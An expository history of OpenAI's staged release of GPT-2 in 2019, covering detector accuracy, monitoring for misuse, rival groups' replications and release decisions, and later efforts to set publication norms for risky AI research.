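In August OpenAI put the accuracy of available detectors in the low to mid 90% range, and lower for text from fine-tuned models. In November it released a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI made it by training RoBERTa, another language model, to tell GPT-2's writing from the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

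Raising a detector's accuracy from 95% to 99.9% greatly reduces false alarms when people write most of the posts. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, so about five out of six flagged posts are false alarms. At 99.9%, the false alarms fall to 990, or about one flagged post in eleven. At 99.99%, about one flagged post in a hundred is a false alarm.

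People can also evade a detector by generating many texts and keeping only the ones it misses, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its own detector would make evasion easier. It wanted platforms to combine detectors with human judgment and information about where a text came from. Shevlane also questions whether websites would pay to run everything their users write through a detector, and whether users would put up with it.

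OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to recognise, but that training a detector on such text made it more accurate and more robust. This gives some support to Vanya Cohen, who had helped build an open copy of GPT-2 as a student at Brown University. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argues that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Researchers could train detectors on the texts OpenAI had published in May, but only OpenAI's partners could fine-tune the full model to see what a determined forger would produce with it.

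### The search for misuse

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist texts. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. Detectors did poorly on this output, but the researchers found that even a poor detector could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. Their work showed that an extremist group could adapt GPT-2, but not whether any group had tried or would gain much over writing its own propaganda.

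A biased model can do harm without anyone intending it. OpenAI tested GPT-2 for some gender, racial and religious biases and described the results in the model card. It said these tests were not comprehensive and that the field needed common standards for such tests.

OpenAI monitored public online forums for actual abuse of GPT-2. By August it had found several beneficial uses, including tools for completing computer code and correcting grammar, but no attempts at malicious use. By November it had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for such schemes and no clear case of misuse.

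Amateurs ask one another for help in public, so this method is reasonably good at finding them. Skilled criminals and government agencies work in private, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. How much OpenAI could learn from finding nothing depends on how much misuse its search would have caught. Suppose it had initially put the chance that someone was abusing the released models at 30%. If its monitoring would catch nine cases in ten, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 4%. If it would catch only one in five, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. The detection rate may be closer to nine in ten for amateurs and one in five for governments.

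### Whether the delay was needed

Even perfect monitoring could not have shown whether OpenAI was right to withhold the full model. Hardly anyone had it for most of the nine months, so OpenAI would have seen no misuse whether the model was harmless or the delay had prevented harm. Monitoring the smaller versions did give OpenAI a modest reason to think that publishing a model half the size had been safe.

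The delay was also shorter in practice than the dates suggest. Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor could have downloaded a comparable model after about four to seven months, because other groups released their own. He calls the staged release "a partial success". By November, models larger than GPT-2 were public, so the last weeks of waiting protected very little. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish.

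Better evidence came after November, once anyone could download the full model. Clark later recalled that people carried out most of the feared abuses with much better models, which suggests that releasing GPT-2 at once would probably have done little damage. OpenAI could not have learned this in February by waiting for misuse of a model it had not released, though it could have run some of the partners' experiments beforehand. So the lack of misuse does not show that the delay was right, or that it was unreasonable when OpenAI chose it.

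Several people judged the staged release by its value as practice. Clark told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and would have to create them if none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but expected it to make others consider the option. Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had also adopted a staged release. He applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

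The staged release gave OpenAI practice in sharing a model with outsiders and studying its effects between releases, but much less in deciding to stop. Readers found the text convincing, extremists could adapt the model, and detectors were not good enough, yet OpenAI went ahead with each release. Those decisions may all have been correct, but without a standard set in advance, nobody could tell what finding would have been serious enough to block publication.

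### Clark's second thoughts in 2024

Five years later Clark had moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing AI forecasters to investors who are right about a market but run out of money before it moves. Clark still thought that risks foreseen by people who understand the technology well will eventually arrive. But he wrote that "we have a poor record" of predicting their timing, scale and severity. He considered this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies.

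His main worry was regulation. Governments are reluctant to give power back, so he wanted them to be extremely cautious about taking it. *GPT2, Five Years On*, a LessWrong post, quotes him as preferring to advocate a couple of ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" rather than bet confidently on one forecast. He thought the February 2019 proposal that governments systematically track what AI can do and how it affects society still met that standard.

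A company's delay is easier to undo than a law, and OpenAI ended its delay within nine months. But Clark's point about timing is still relevant to staged release. Most of the abuses OpenAI had feared came years later and with other models, so a pause of about three months between versions of GPT-2 was unlikely to reveal them. Pauses of that length are more useful for finding dangers that appear soon after release.

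### The dispute of March 2025

In the 2025 post that Brundage objected to, OpenAI contrasted its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 with what it now calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems, learns from how people use them, and improves the next ones. Brundage replied that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. In remarks reported by Nolan, he said that OpenAI had published the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution.

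Brundage's description fits the period from May 2019 onwards. It fits February less well, because OpenAI had not yet promised to release anything further and its policy looked like what Shevlane calls "partial release". Perhaps the staff already expected to publish the rest, but the public could not have known that.

OpenAI also seems to have changed the passage that Brundage criticised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate to their apparent power", a stronger admission of error than "outsized". In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, TechCrunch reports that Brundage distinguished between judging the caution by what OpenAI knew in 2019 and judging it by how things turned out. His argument is stronger, because OpenAI could not yet know that GPT-2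 would do little harm. The lack of harm is good evidence that an immediate release would have been fine, but OpenAI did not have that evidence when it made the decision.

Mowshowitz agreed that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight". He thought a gradual release was meant to test whether a system is harmless while its developer can still turn it off, and that OpenAI had done this with GPT-2. He was only half right, because OpenAI could still withhold the larger versions but could not turn off the ones people had downloaded. He noted elsewhere in the essay that a developer can move much faster when it keeps control of the model, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

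Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. GPT-2 nearly met this condition, since its four versions shared a design and differed mainly in size. A new generation of models can differ from the last in its capabilities, so a year without apparent problems from the old one is weaker evidence that the new one is safe to release.

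## Whether other developers held back too, 2019

OpenAI could slow GPT-2's spread only if everyone else able to build such a model also kept theirs private. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had published a full-sized copy. OpenAI wrote on 20 August that "coordination is difficult, but possible." Two graduate students at Brown University put a copy online two days later.

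At least eight other groups trained models of the same kind that year. Six of them withheld the weights of their largest model at least until the Brown copy appeared.

| Developer | Largest model (parameters) | Announced in 2019 | What the developer did with its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not stated | May | Withheld them |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute (Grover) | 1.5 billion | May | Shared them with approved researchers, then published them in September |
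| Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | 1.5 billion | June | Withheld them after announcing that he would publish |
| Facebook and Harvard | 1.4 billion | June | Withheld them |
| AI21 | Not stated | August | Withheld them, but published a 345-million version |
| Nvidia | 8.3 billion | August | Withheld them, but published the training code |
| Students at Brown University | 1.5 billion | August | Published them |
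| Salesforce | 1.6 billion | September | Published them |

### Holding back without agreeing

The Grover team followed OpenAI's example in part, although its leader thought OpenAI was wrong. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues, to whom OpenAI had offered only a demonstration of GPT-2, started their own model in April and finished it in late May. Given details such as a headline and a web address, Grover writes a matching news article. The team's paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), reports that readers trusted propaganda articles more after Grover had rewritten them. Zellers told Shevlane that Grover also needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce a realistic article, so it was probably the better tool for the abuse OpenAI feared most.

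Zellers thought withholding such models was the biggest danger, because defenders needed to study them and Grover was good at recognising machine-written news. He would have liked to publish the largest version at once, but other language researchers had told him they considered these models dangerous, and he didn't want to "rub people the wrong way". So the team published the training code, the smaller models and its detectors, and gave the largest model to researchers who asked for it. More than 30 research teams had it by the time Zellers explained his reasons in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He admitted there that his team had made up its rules alone, and that the next group with a larger model might choose different ones.

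This arrangement offered weak protection. Zellers vetted applicants by searching for their names on Google. The public detectors were also adapted versions of the generator, and Shevlane wonders whether an attacker could have reverse-engineered the generator from them. In September the team published the largest model too, reasoning that other large models were already public.

Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that releasing first would have been unfair, given how much the company had borrowed from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It still followed OpenAI's schedule, out of respect for "colleagues who have thought hard about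 these issues".

The largest companies said less. Facebook and Harvard researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for a paper on detecting machine-written text and did not publish it. Google withheld a chatbot model in January 2020, citing work still to do on safety and bias, and Microsoft kept a 17-billion-parameter model private a month later. Shevlane could not interview any of these teams. His evidence about Microsoft's motive comes from Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, who attributed the decision to worries about machine-written text but had an interest in believing that OpenAI's example had worked.

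Shevlane also offered a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI had drawn enough attention to change how the press covered AI. A company that published a large language model in 2019 could expect hostile headlines. He added that companies were better placed than universities to respond to such pressure because they employed lawyers, publicists and policy staff, and could block a researcher's release through internal review.

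Most of these developers held back out of courtesy, caution about publicity, or a belief that OpenAI would publish soon. Few did so because they thought GPT-2 was dangerous. This is encouraging in one way, since rivals can coordinate without first agreeing about the risk. But courtesy is a weak reason to keep a valuable model private for long. AI21 held back out of respect for its colleagues, and might not have kept waiting if OpenAI had asked for five years.

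### The student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the full GPT-2. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. He told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as "a big entity that's hoarding information", and that its warnings made the project more attractive because it was "much cooler to do something scary". He estimated that OpenAI's published code gave him about 80% of what he needed. The rest took him around 200 hours, though he had never worked with this type of model.

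Leahy also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark and some of the GPT-2 researchers. Clark described the possible abuses in more detail than OpenAI had given in public, using the example of Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy was more worried but still inclined to publish.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, the Berkeley institute that had stopped publishing most of its own work the year before. Shlegeris said he didn't expect the model itself to do much harm. He was concerned about much more powerful future systems, whose developers would need time to make them safe and should not feel pushed to rush them out. He saw GPT-2's staged release as an early step towards a norm of caution. Leahy agreed immediately and dropped his plan. He thought there was a small chance that GPT-2 would become a case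 study in how the field set its norms, and he didn't want people to remember him as the first to break one.

Leahy gave up very little by withholding his copy, because it was far worse than the real GPT-2. It was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published, so it would have been of no use to a forger. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and could have fixed the model with more data and another month. Leahy already admired MIRI, which may have made him unusually easy for Shlegeris to persuade.

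OpenAI had justified withholding GPT-2 mainly by its possible abuses, but Leahy kept to his plan after a private briefing on them. He changed it once someone asked him to help establish a habit that would matter later. OpenAI's staff also believed the habit would matter, but had said so less prominently. Leahy did not come to oppose publishing in general. He later co-founded EleutherAI, a collective that works to open-source AI research, according to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*.

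### Two groups that published

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown master's students, had no experience with language models when they began. They explained their decision in *OpenGPT-2*, a post written with two colleagues. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that their own work had just shown it wasn't. They added that many other people could do the same, and that defenders needed strong models to recognise machine-written text. On standard tests their copy scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the half-sized version OpenAI had released that week.

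The students' first argument, that others would publish such a model anyway, is partly self-fulfilling, because it comes true if every group able to build one acts on it. But the students had judged the field correctly, since Salesforce published a slightly larger model within weeks.

They had also built their copy by adapting Grover's training code. The Grover team had withheld its best model but published the code for training one, which shortened the work of the first group to publish. OpenAI had likewise helped Leahy, on a smaller scale, by publishing code he used. Salesforce and Nvidia trained partly on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the training data that OpenAI had withheld.

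The Brown students sent GPT-2's developers technical questions several times and got no reply. They did not tell OpenAI's policy team what they planned. Leahy, who had announced his plan publicly, had a call with OpenAI within a day. A call might not have changed the minds of Gokaslan and Cohen, who wanted to test OpenAI's strategy, but by leaving their questions unanswered, OpenAI missed a chance to talk to them.

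Salesforce, the business-software company, gave the fullest defence of publishing. Its model, CTRL, had 1.63 billion parameters and took instructions as "control codes". A user could ask for text in the style of a product review or a particular Reddit forum, or make up a web address containing a date and a subject and get a matching article. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to criminals, and CTRL largely removed that obstacle.

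Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) argued in *CTRL* that science depends on openness, and that history shows voluntary moratoriums to be inadequate for technologies with so many uses. They imagined possible abuses in advance and, instead of delaying the release, asked experts at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, to review it. They also published a code of conduct, which they acknowledged had no legal force, and an email address where users could report what they were doing with the model. OpenAI was working with the same association on publication norms at the time, but Salesforce, which developed CTRL, did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

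These steps might have helped Salesforce notice problems, but it could do nothing about them once people had downloaded the weights. Salesforce's historical argument is stronger, because physicists' first attempt at secrecy in 1939 failed when a single laboratory refused to join. But Salesforce was in the same position as that laboratory, and it cited the weakness of voluntary restraint as a reason not to take part.

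### What Nvidia released, and who paid for the copies

In August, Nvidia, whose GPUs most developers use to train their models, announced a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) explain in *Megatron-LM* how they split each copy of the model across 8 GPUs and trained on 512 in all. They say they published their code and their training and evaluation pipelines, but they did not publish the weights. Cameron told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings.

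Nvidia had little need to publish the weights. It sells processors, so it benefits when other people train large models, and the code it released helps them do so. Gokaslan said that with enough money, a high-school student could have used the code to train a model like GPT-2. Withholding the weights therefore helped prevent misuse by people without computing power but did not slow rival laboratories.

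Google had a similar motive. Code for training a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip, and Google wanted people to use its own, called TPUs, so its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme lent them to researchers for free. Leahy had almost given up on his copy of GPT-2 because the machines he was using had too little memory. When the programme's staff asked for feedback, he mentioned the project, and they offered him a much larger system.

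The same programme supplied the Brown students with computing power, but this time its staff asked them to release the model quietly. According to Gokaslan, Google did not want a news story about it "giving out lots of dangerous compute". He thought Google wanted more published research that depended on its chips. Shevlane finds this convincing, though neither had confirmation from Google. The Grover and Salesforce teams also thanked Google for help with computing. Google's cloud business was helping outsiders copy the model OpenAI had withheld while Google's own researchers were preparing to withhold a chatbot.

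Jeremy Howard had estimated in February that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, half of it for trial and error. The actual training runs were cheaper.

| Project | Value of the computing | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | $25,000 | The team spent another $10,000 on collecting data |
| CTRL | About $26,000 | 256 TPU cores for two weeks, at the price the Grover team gave |
| Leahy's copy | $43,000 | Free from Google |
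| Brown copy | $50,000 | Free from Google; ten versions used about $500,000 in all |

The first of the Brown students' ten versions was the best, so they could have saved most of the $500,000. Gokaslan thought someone could train a copy for less than $10,000 by using slower machines and waiting more than a month. Most students could not afford either sum, which is why Google's generosity mattered.

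### How much time the others bought

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February and published the full model on 5 November, 264 days later. The Brown University copy came out on 22 August, 189 days after the announcement. For the last 75 days, OpenAI withheld the full model while anyone could download a near equivalent. The delay was even shorter for people with some skill at deception.

| What someone needed to do | First opportunity | Days after 14 February |
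|---|---|---|
| Pass as a researcher and ask for the largest Grover model | Late May | About 100 |
| Download a near copy of the full GPT-2 | 22 August | 189 |
| Download the full GPT-2 itself | 5 November | 264 |

Anyone who could train a model did not have to wait for any of these dates. The Grover team took less than two months from start to finish.

Most of the 189-day delay can't be credited to coordination, because building a copy took time whether or not anyone wanted to hold back. The Grover team had a full-size model in late May and chose not to publish it. If it had, the public would have had such a model after about 15 weeks instead of 27. Restraint by OpenAI's rivals therefore accounts for at least 12 weeks of the delay, and perhaps more if Hugging Face had an equally large model earlier in the spring.

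Twelve weeks is a modest gain, but OpenAI got it without a contract, a law or any way to punish defectors.

### Why the least willing group decides

If six groups can each publish a model and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that all six hold back is 0.9^6, or about 53%. The groups' average caution matters less than the caution of the least cautious group. If five are certain to hold back and the sixth has a 60% chance of publishing, the average chance of publishing is still 10%, but the chance that the model stays private falls to 40%. If the sixth is certain to publish, the other five can only delay the model's release by holding back.

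Large companies already had reasons to avoid bad publicity, so OpenAI had the most to gain from persuading other groups. Those groups were also the least inclined to listen. Two students who wanted to prove a point and a company that did not believe in moratoriums ended the delay.

The calculation also assumes that each group chose independently, but in 2019 the choices affected one another. The first group to publish risked being remembered for it, as Leahy feared. That risk mostly disappeared after the Brown copy came out. The Grover team then cited the other public models as its reason for releasing its own, and the wide availability of such models contributed to OpenAI's decision in November.

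### When well-meaning groups judge alone

A model can get out this way even if every group cares only about the public good. Nick Bostrom and two Oxford colleagues named the problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides by their own estimate of whether it would do good. Estimates vary, and the person with the most optimistic one acts. The more people there are, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

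Suppose publishing a model would do more harm than good, and each of six groups has a 10% chance of honestly concluding the opposite. If each acts on its own judgment, there is a 47% chance that at least one publishes. If they vote and publish only when at least four are in favor, the chance of a mistaken release falls to about 0.13%. Both figures are correct only if the groups make their errors independently. Groups that have read the same papers and share the same enthusiasm for openness will often be wrong together, so a real vote would help less.

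Voting is one of several remedies, and developers in 2019 happened to use most of the others. Developers can discuss their reasons before anyone acts, as Leahy did when he invited objections. If several competent groups could have published and none has, a group that wants to publish should suspect from their silence that it is the outlier. AI21 reasoned somewhat like this when it deferred to people who had thought hard about the issue. Everyone can also leave the decision to one party, as Hugging Face left it to OpenAI.

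Each remedy has a drawback. Deferring to OpenAI gave it control over when its rivals published, though nobody had chosen it for that role. If everyone had to agree before anything came out, the most pessimistic group could block a useful release indefinitely. The remedies also don't help much with groups that have different aims. Google's cloud staff were selling computing power, so they had no obvious misjudgment for others to correct.

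Little harm followed from the release of GPT-2 or its copies, so Gokaslan and Cohen may have judged the danger better than OpenAI did. That would not justify the procedure they used, because a group that dangerously underestimated the risk could have followed it just as easily.

### What the laboratories knew about one another

All these remedies require groups to know who else has a model, and in 2019 they mostly did not. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI was unsure whether other laboratories would develop something similar and how soon they would publish it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that after nine months of trying to find out, OpenAI was still "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". It had talked to more than five groups, but it could not learn from a conversation in June what a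 group would have ready by August.

OpenAI gave practical reasons for this in its August post. The discussions required people to speak candidly about proprietary systems, it was unclear whom to approach at each organisation, and no one had a procedure for discussing unreleased research with a competitor. Large companies at least had counterparts to call, and Cameron was in touch with Microsoft's responsible-AI office, but there was no such office for students.

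Solaiman and colleagues accepted that laboratories have legitimate reasons to keep unfinished work private, but urged them to try ways of communicating with one another, since the effect of one group's decision to publish often depends on what the others do. That advice conflicts with one argument for secrecy. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know their rivals' capabilities often take more risks than teams that don't. Laboratories that wanted to coordinate their releases would have to tell one another how far along they were, and a laboratory that learned it was slightly behind might hurry.

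## Attempts to turn the experiment into shared rules, 2019–2021

By October 2019 several groups had built large text generators, and each had made its own rules for releasing them. That month in Lawfare, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof described OpenAI as a "norm entrepreneur", someone who sets out to change what others regard as acceptable. Any common rule would have to address whether publishing a risky result gives more help to people who would misuse it or to people who would guard against misuse. OpenAI and its critics had both argued this question mostly by analogy with computer security.

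### Who gains from a published result

Shevlane and his Oxford colleague Allan Dafoe examined this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which they presented in February 2020. They start with the attackers, arguing that publication helps a criminal little if he would have made the discovery anyway or learned it from another criminal.

Researchers often add that someone else will soon publish the same thing, as the Brown students had argued. Shevlane and Dafoe give this argument no weight and want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. This is a good way to test a norm, since nothing would be withheld if everyone used the same excuse. But it doesn't help much in predicting what one laboratory will achieve by withholding its work, because that still depends on what its rivals do.

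To use a paper, attackers must also notice it, understand it, and supply the money and any missing skill. Publication therefore most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to find it. Suppose an amateur has a 5% chance of building a working tool with a paper and no chance without it. For a competent criminal group the figures are 80% and 10%, and for a government laboratory 95% and 85%. Publishing would raise the amateur's chance by 5 percentage points, the laboratory's by 10 and the criminal group's by 70.

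Who benefits from a release depends on what the developer releases. An original idea mostly helps experts who nearly had it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help people who could not pay for the training.

Defenders, too, may already know about a danger or be unable to use the research. Whether publication protects anyone also depends on how many people start looking for a remedy, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. These conditions are much more favorable for software flaws than for methods of imitating people.

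| | A flaw in software | A method for faking text or voices |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some governments might; few others would have had the original idea |
| Is there a good remedy? | Usually a patch, within weeks, that removes the flaw | Sometimes, but forgers can train a generator to evade detectors |
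| Can the remedy spread? | Often automatically, through updates | Only slowly, if people have to change how they judge a voice or a text |

The last row matters most to their argument. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The attack exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that they cannot change quickly. Warning the public about fake messages may also lead people to doubt real ones.

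Physical locks raise a similar problem. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, though he had followed the customs of his own field.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases". They did not estimate the fraction, and their examples illustrate the argument without testing it. They also considered only deliberate misuse, so a laboratory could not use their list of factors to judge whether its paper would help a rival catch up.

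### The case for publishing

Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, had argued the opposite in The Gradient. He thought the models of 2019 could do little damage. News articles run to several paragraphs and refer to many facts, which makes fakes easier to spot. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, and it recognised 96% of GPT-2's articles without any training on them. Propaganda also has to stay on message, so a forger would need a lot of human labour to direct the program.

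Zellers thought a serious adversary would ignore Grover and train a larger model, so defenders needed the strongest available generator to practise against. He considered letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights, but expected this would either fail to stop misuse or hinder defensive work.

Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, gave opposite reasons for releasing language models openly. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL that September, he accepted that they were, and gave this as a reason for openness. In Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, he wrote that researchers needed access to tools that "expose and guard against potentially malicious use cases". He may have learned more about the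 risks in between, but a risk assessment can hardly change the decision if a model's harmlessness and its danger both count in favour of releasing it.

Zellers's accuracy figures are less reassuring than they look, because his own team found that the detector did worse on fakes that a forger had already screened with it, unless it could train on many of them. His point about steering also soon became outdated, when CTRL made text easier to steer. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a whole line of research, because a weakness in one model may disappear in the next.

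His argument about what defenders need was stronger. OpenAI's terms had been too narrow for his group's work on detection, and a policy that withholds a model from the people who would build safeguards loses much of the benefit of delaying its release. Neither side had any record of real attacks to cite, so they argued about which field AI most resembled.

### What the first proposals asked for

In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) wanted researchers to treat release as separate decisions about what to release, when, and to whom, rather than as a single yes-or-no choice. A developer can set a date in advance, review the risk every two months, release in stages, or wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing first. Hugging Face had chosen that last option when it promised to wait for OpenAI. The recipients might be the whole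 public, people the developer approves one by one, or people an outside body has cleared for a given level of risk.

Ovadya and Whittlestone recommended no particular combination, and they explained why a rule would be hard to write. Two harmless results can combine into a dangerous one. Progress often comes in steps too small for anyone to say which one made the work dangerous. In some fields the goal itself is hazardous, since a program that converses convincingly can manipulate people as well as comfort them. And if most laboratories agree to hold something back, a "defector" that ignores the agreement gains an advantage. They still thought a delay could do some good, but they had no solution to the problem of defectors.

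Even a warning can encourage the misuse it describes. Publicity about voice cloning, for example, may give swindlers the idea of faking calls, but telephone companies may do nothing to stop such calls until the public is worried.

They mainly asked conferences and funders for regular workshops on release, paid experts who could assess hazards that machine-learning researchers don't understand, and a proper vetting system to replace the Google searches that Zellers had relied on. Later that year, Whittlestone and Ovadya listed questions that remained open, including who should make these decisions and who should manage and pay for the process.

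In OpenAI's report accompanying the full GPT-2 in November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues advised AI developers to build frameworks for weighing harm against benefit, involve outsiders in assessing risk, and open channels of communication between laboratories. In asking for frameworks, they were mostly admitting that OpenAI had found the weighing difficult. Their advice on sharing was more developed. OpenAI had negotiated separately with each partner, and they suggested instead vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models. They also recognized that each additional partner makes a leak more likely, and that private sharing could leave out researchers who have little computing power of their own.

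The same report summarises the agreement that OpenAI's partners signed. A partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Only the partner's liability was unlimited. The agreement gave OpenAI a legally enforceable power to review partners' work before publication, but no one had a similar power over OpenAI.

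### The Partnership on AI

OpenAI began looking for wider agreement within weeks of announcing GPT-2. In early March 2019, it and the Partnership on AI, the association that later reviewed CTRL for Salesforce, held a dinner at which researchers acted as an imaginary company's review panel. They had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough in video generation, automated detection of software flaws, or conversation and reading comprehension.

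*When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, reports that guests at the discussion treated review as a way to gain time. Another laboratory would probably publish something similar within months or years, so a panel had to ask what anyone could do to prepare in the meantime. Several guests doubted that a company could keep a large project secret. Many thought it easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it.

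Afterwards, 20 researchers answered a short poll. Some thought openness was still best in almost every case, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same standards. The sample was tiny, and Leibowicz and colleagues call it unscientific, but the results match the next two years rather well, when people wanted common rules without agreeing on what those rules should require.

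OpenAI and the Partnership on AI started a joint project on publication norms that June. After many workshops and consultations, the Partnership published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper with six recommendations for three groups.

| Who should act | What the white paper asks of them |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report a paper's purpose, its contribution, its possible consequences and the computing power used |
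| | Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research |
| Heads of research groups | Review possible consequences early, while a project can still change |
| | Commend people who point out risks |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how seriously authors have considered consequences |
| | Set up a separate expert review for papers that may be too risky to publish |

Researchers reporting small advances could cite an existing discussion of the risks, while those announcing a breakthrough should write their own. The separate review panel could ask for cuts, a staged release or restricted access to code before it considered rejecting a paper. The Partnership warned reviewers not to punish authors for the risks they listed, since authors would then learn to hide them. It also worried that researchers would treat the exercise as a formality.

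This is sensible advice for an academic paper. But OpenAI had announced GPT-2 on its own website, so no conference reviewer could have delayed it. The Partnership recognised that AI companies often draw no clear line between publishing research and launching a product, and it left product launches for later work. It also said that the field needed more coordination, but its six recommendations did not include telling competitors about unreleased models or waiting for competitors, even though better communication between laboratories had been one of OpenAI's three requests in 2019.

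### What researchers said they wanted

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) provides much better evidence of opinion in the field than the dinner poll. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of it.

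In one question, Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should, taking the cost into account, adopt pre-publication review for work with "some chance of adverse impacts". They defined this review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing such work. The lead and senior authors had to take part, the discussion had to last at least an hour, and it had to be able to change what the group published.

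Of the 373 people asked the question, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. Another 19% somewhat disagreed, 14% strongly disagreed, and the rest didn't know. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it more priority, were more supportive.

A 59% majority is substantial for a community that had protested loudly in February, but the respondents were endorsing an hour's conversation inside their own institution, with the authors in the room. Nobody asked them about an outside panel with a veto. The respondents were also less cited than the people who didn't reply, and more of them worked at universities, so the senior industry researchers who would decide whether to release the next large model were probably under-represented.

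Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share their work. Each respondent rated three outputs, chosen at random from seven, on a scale from 0 (it doesn't matter) to 5 (researchers must share it every time).

| Output | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High-level description of the methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of the methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
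| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

For the high-level description, 84% of respondents chose the top of the scale, compared with only 22% for the trained model. On average, respondents thought the field should encourage people to share their models but not require it.

OpenAI had therefore published the things researchers cared about most and withheld the one they cared about least. The custom it broke was weaker than the outcry suggested, unless months of argument over GPT-2 had already changed researchers' minds. A single survey can't show whether they had. A norm based on these ratings would do more against misuse by amateurs than against a race, since it would make publishing detailed methods nearly compulsory.

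### Conference rules

NeurIPS made the first rule that reached a large part of the field. For its 2020 conference, it required authors to submit a statement on their work's broader impact on society. It also used a form of pre-publication review and, according to Zhang and colleagues, rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics reviewers. Ethical grounds can include how researchers treated people or data, so we can't tell from the figure how many results the conference considered too dangerous to publish.

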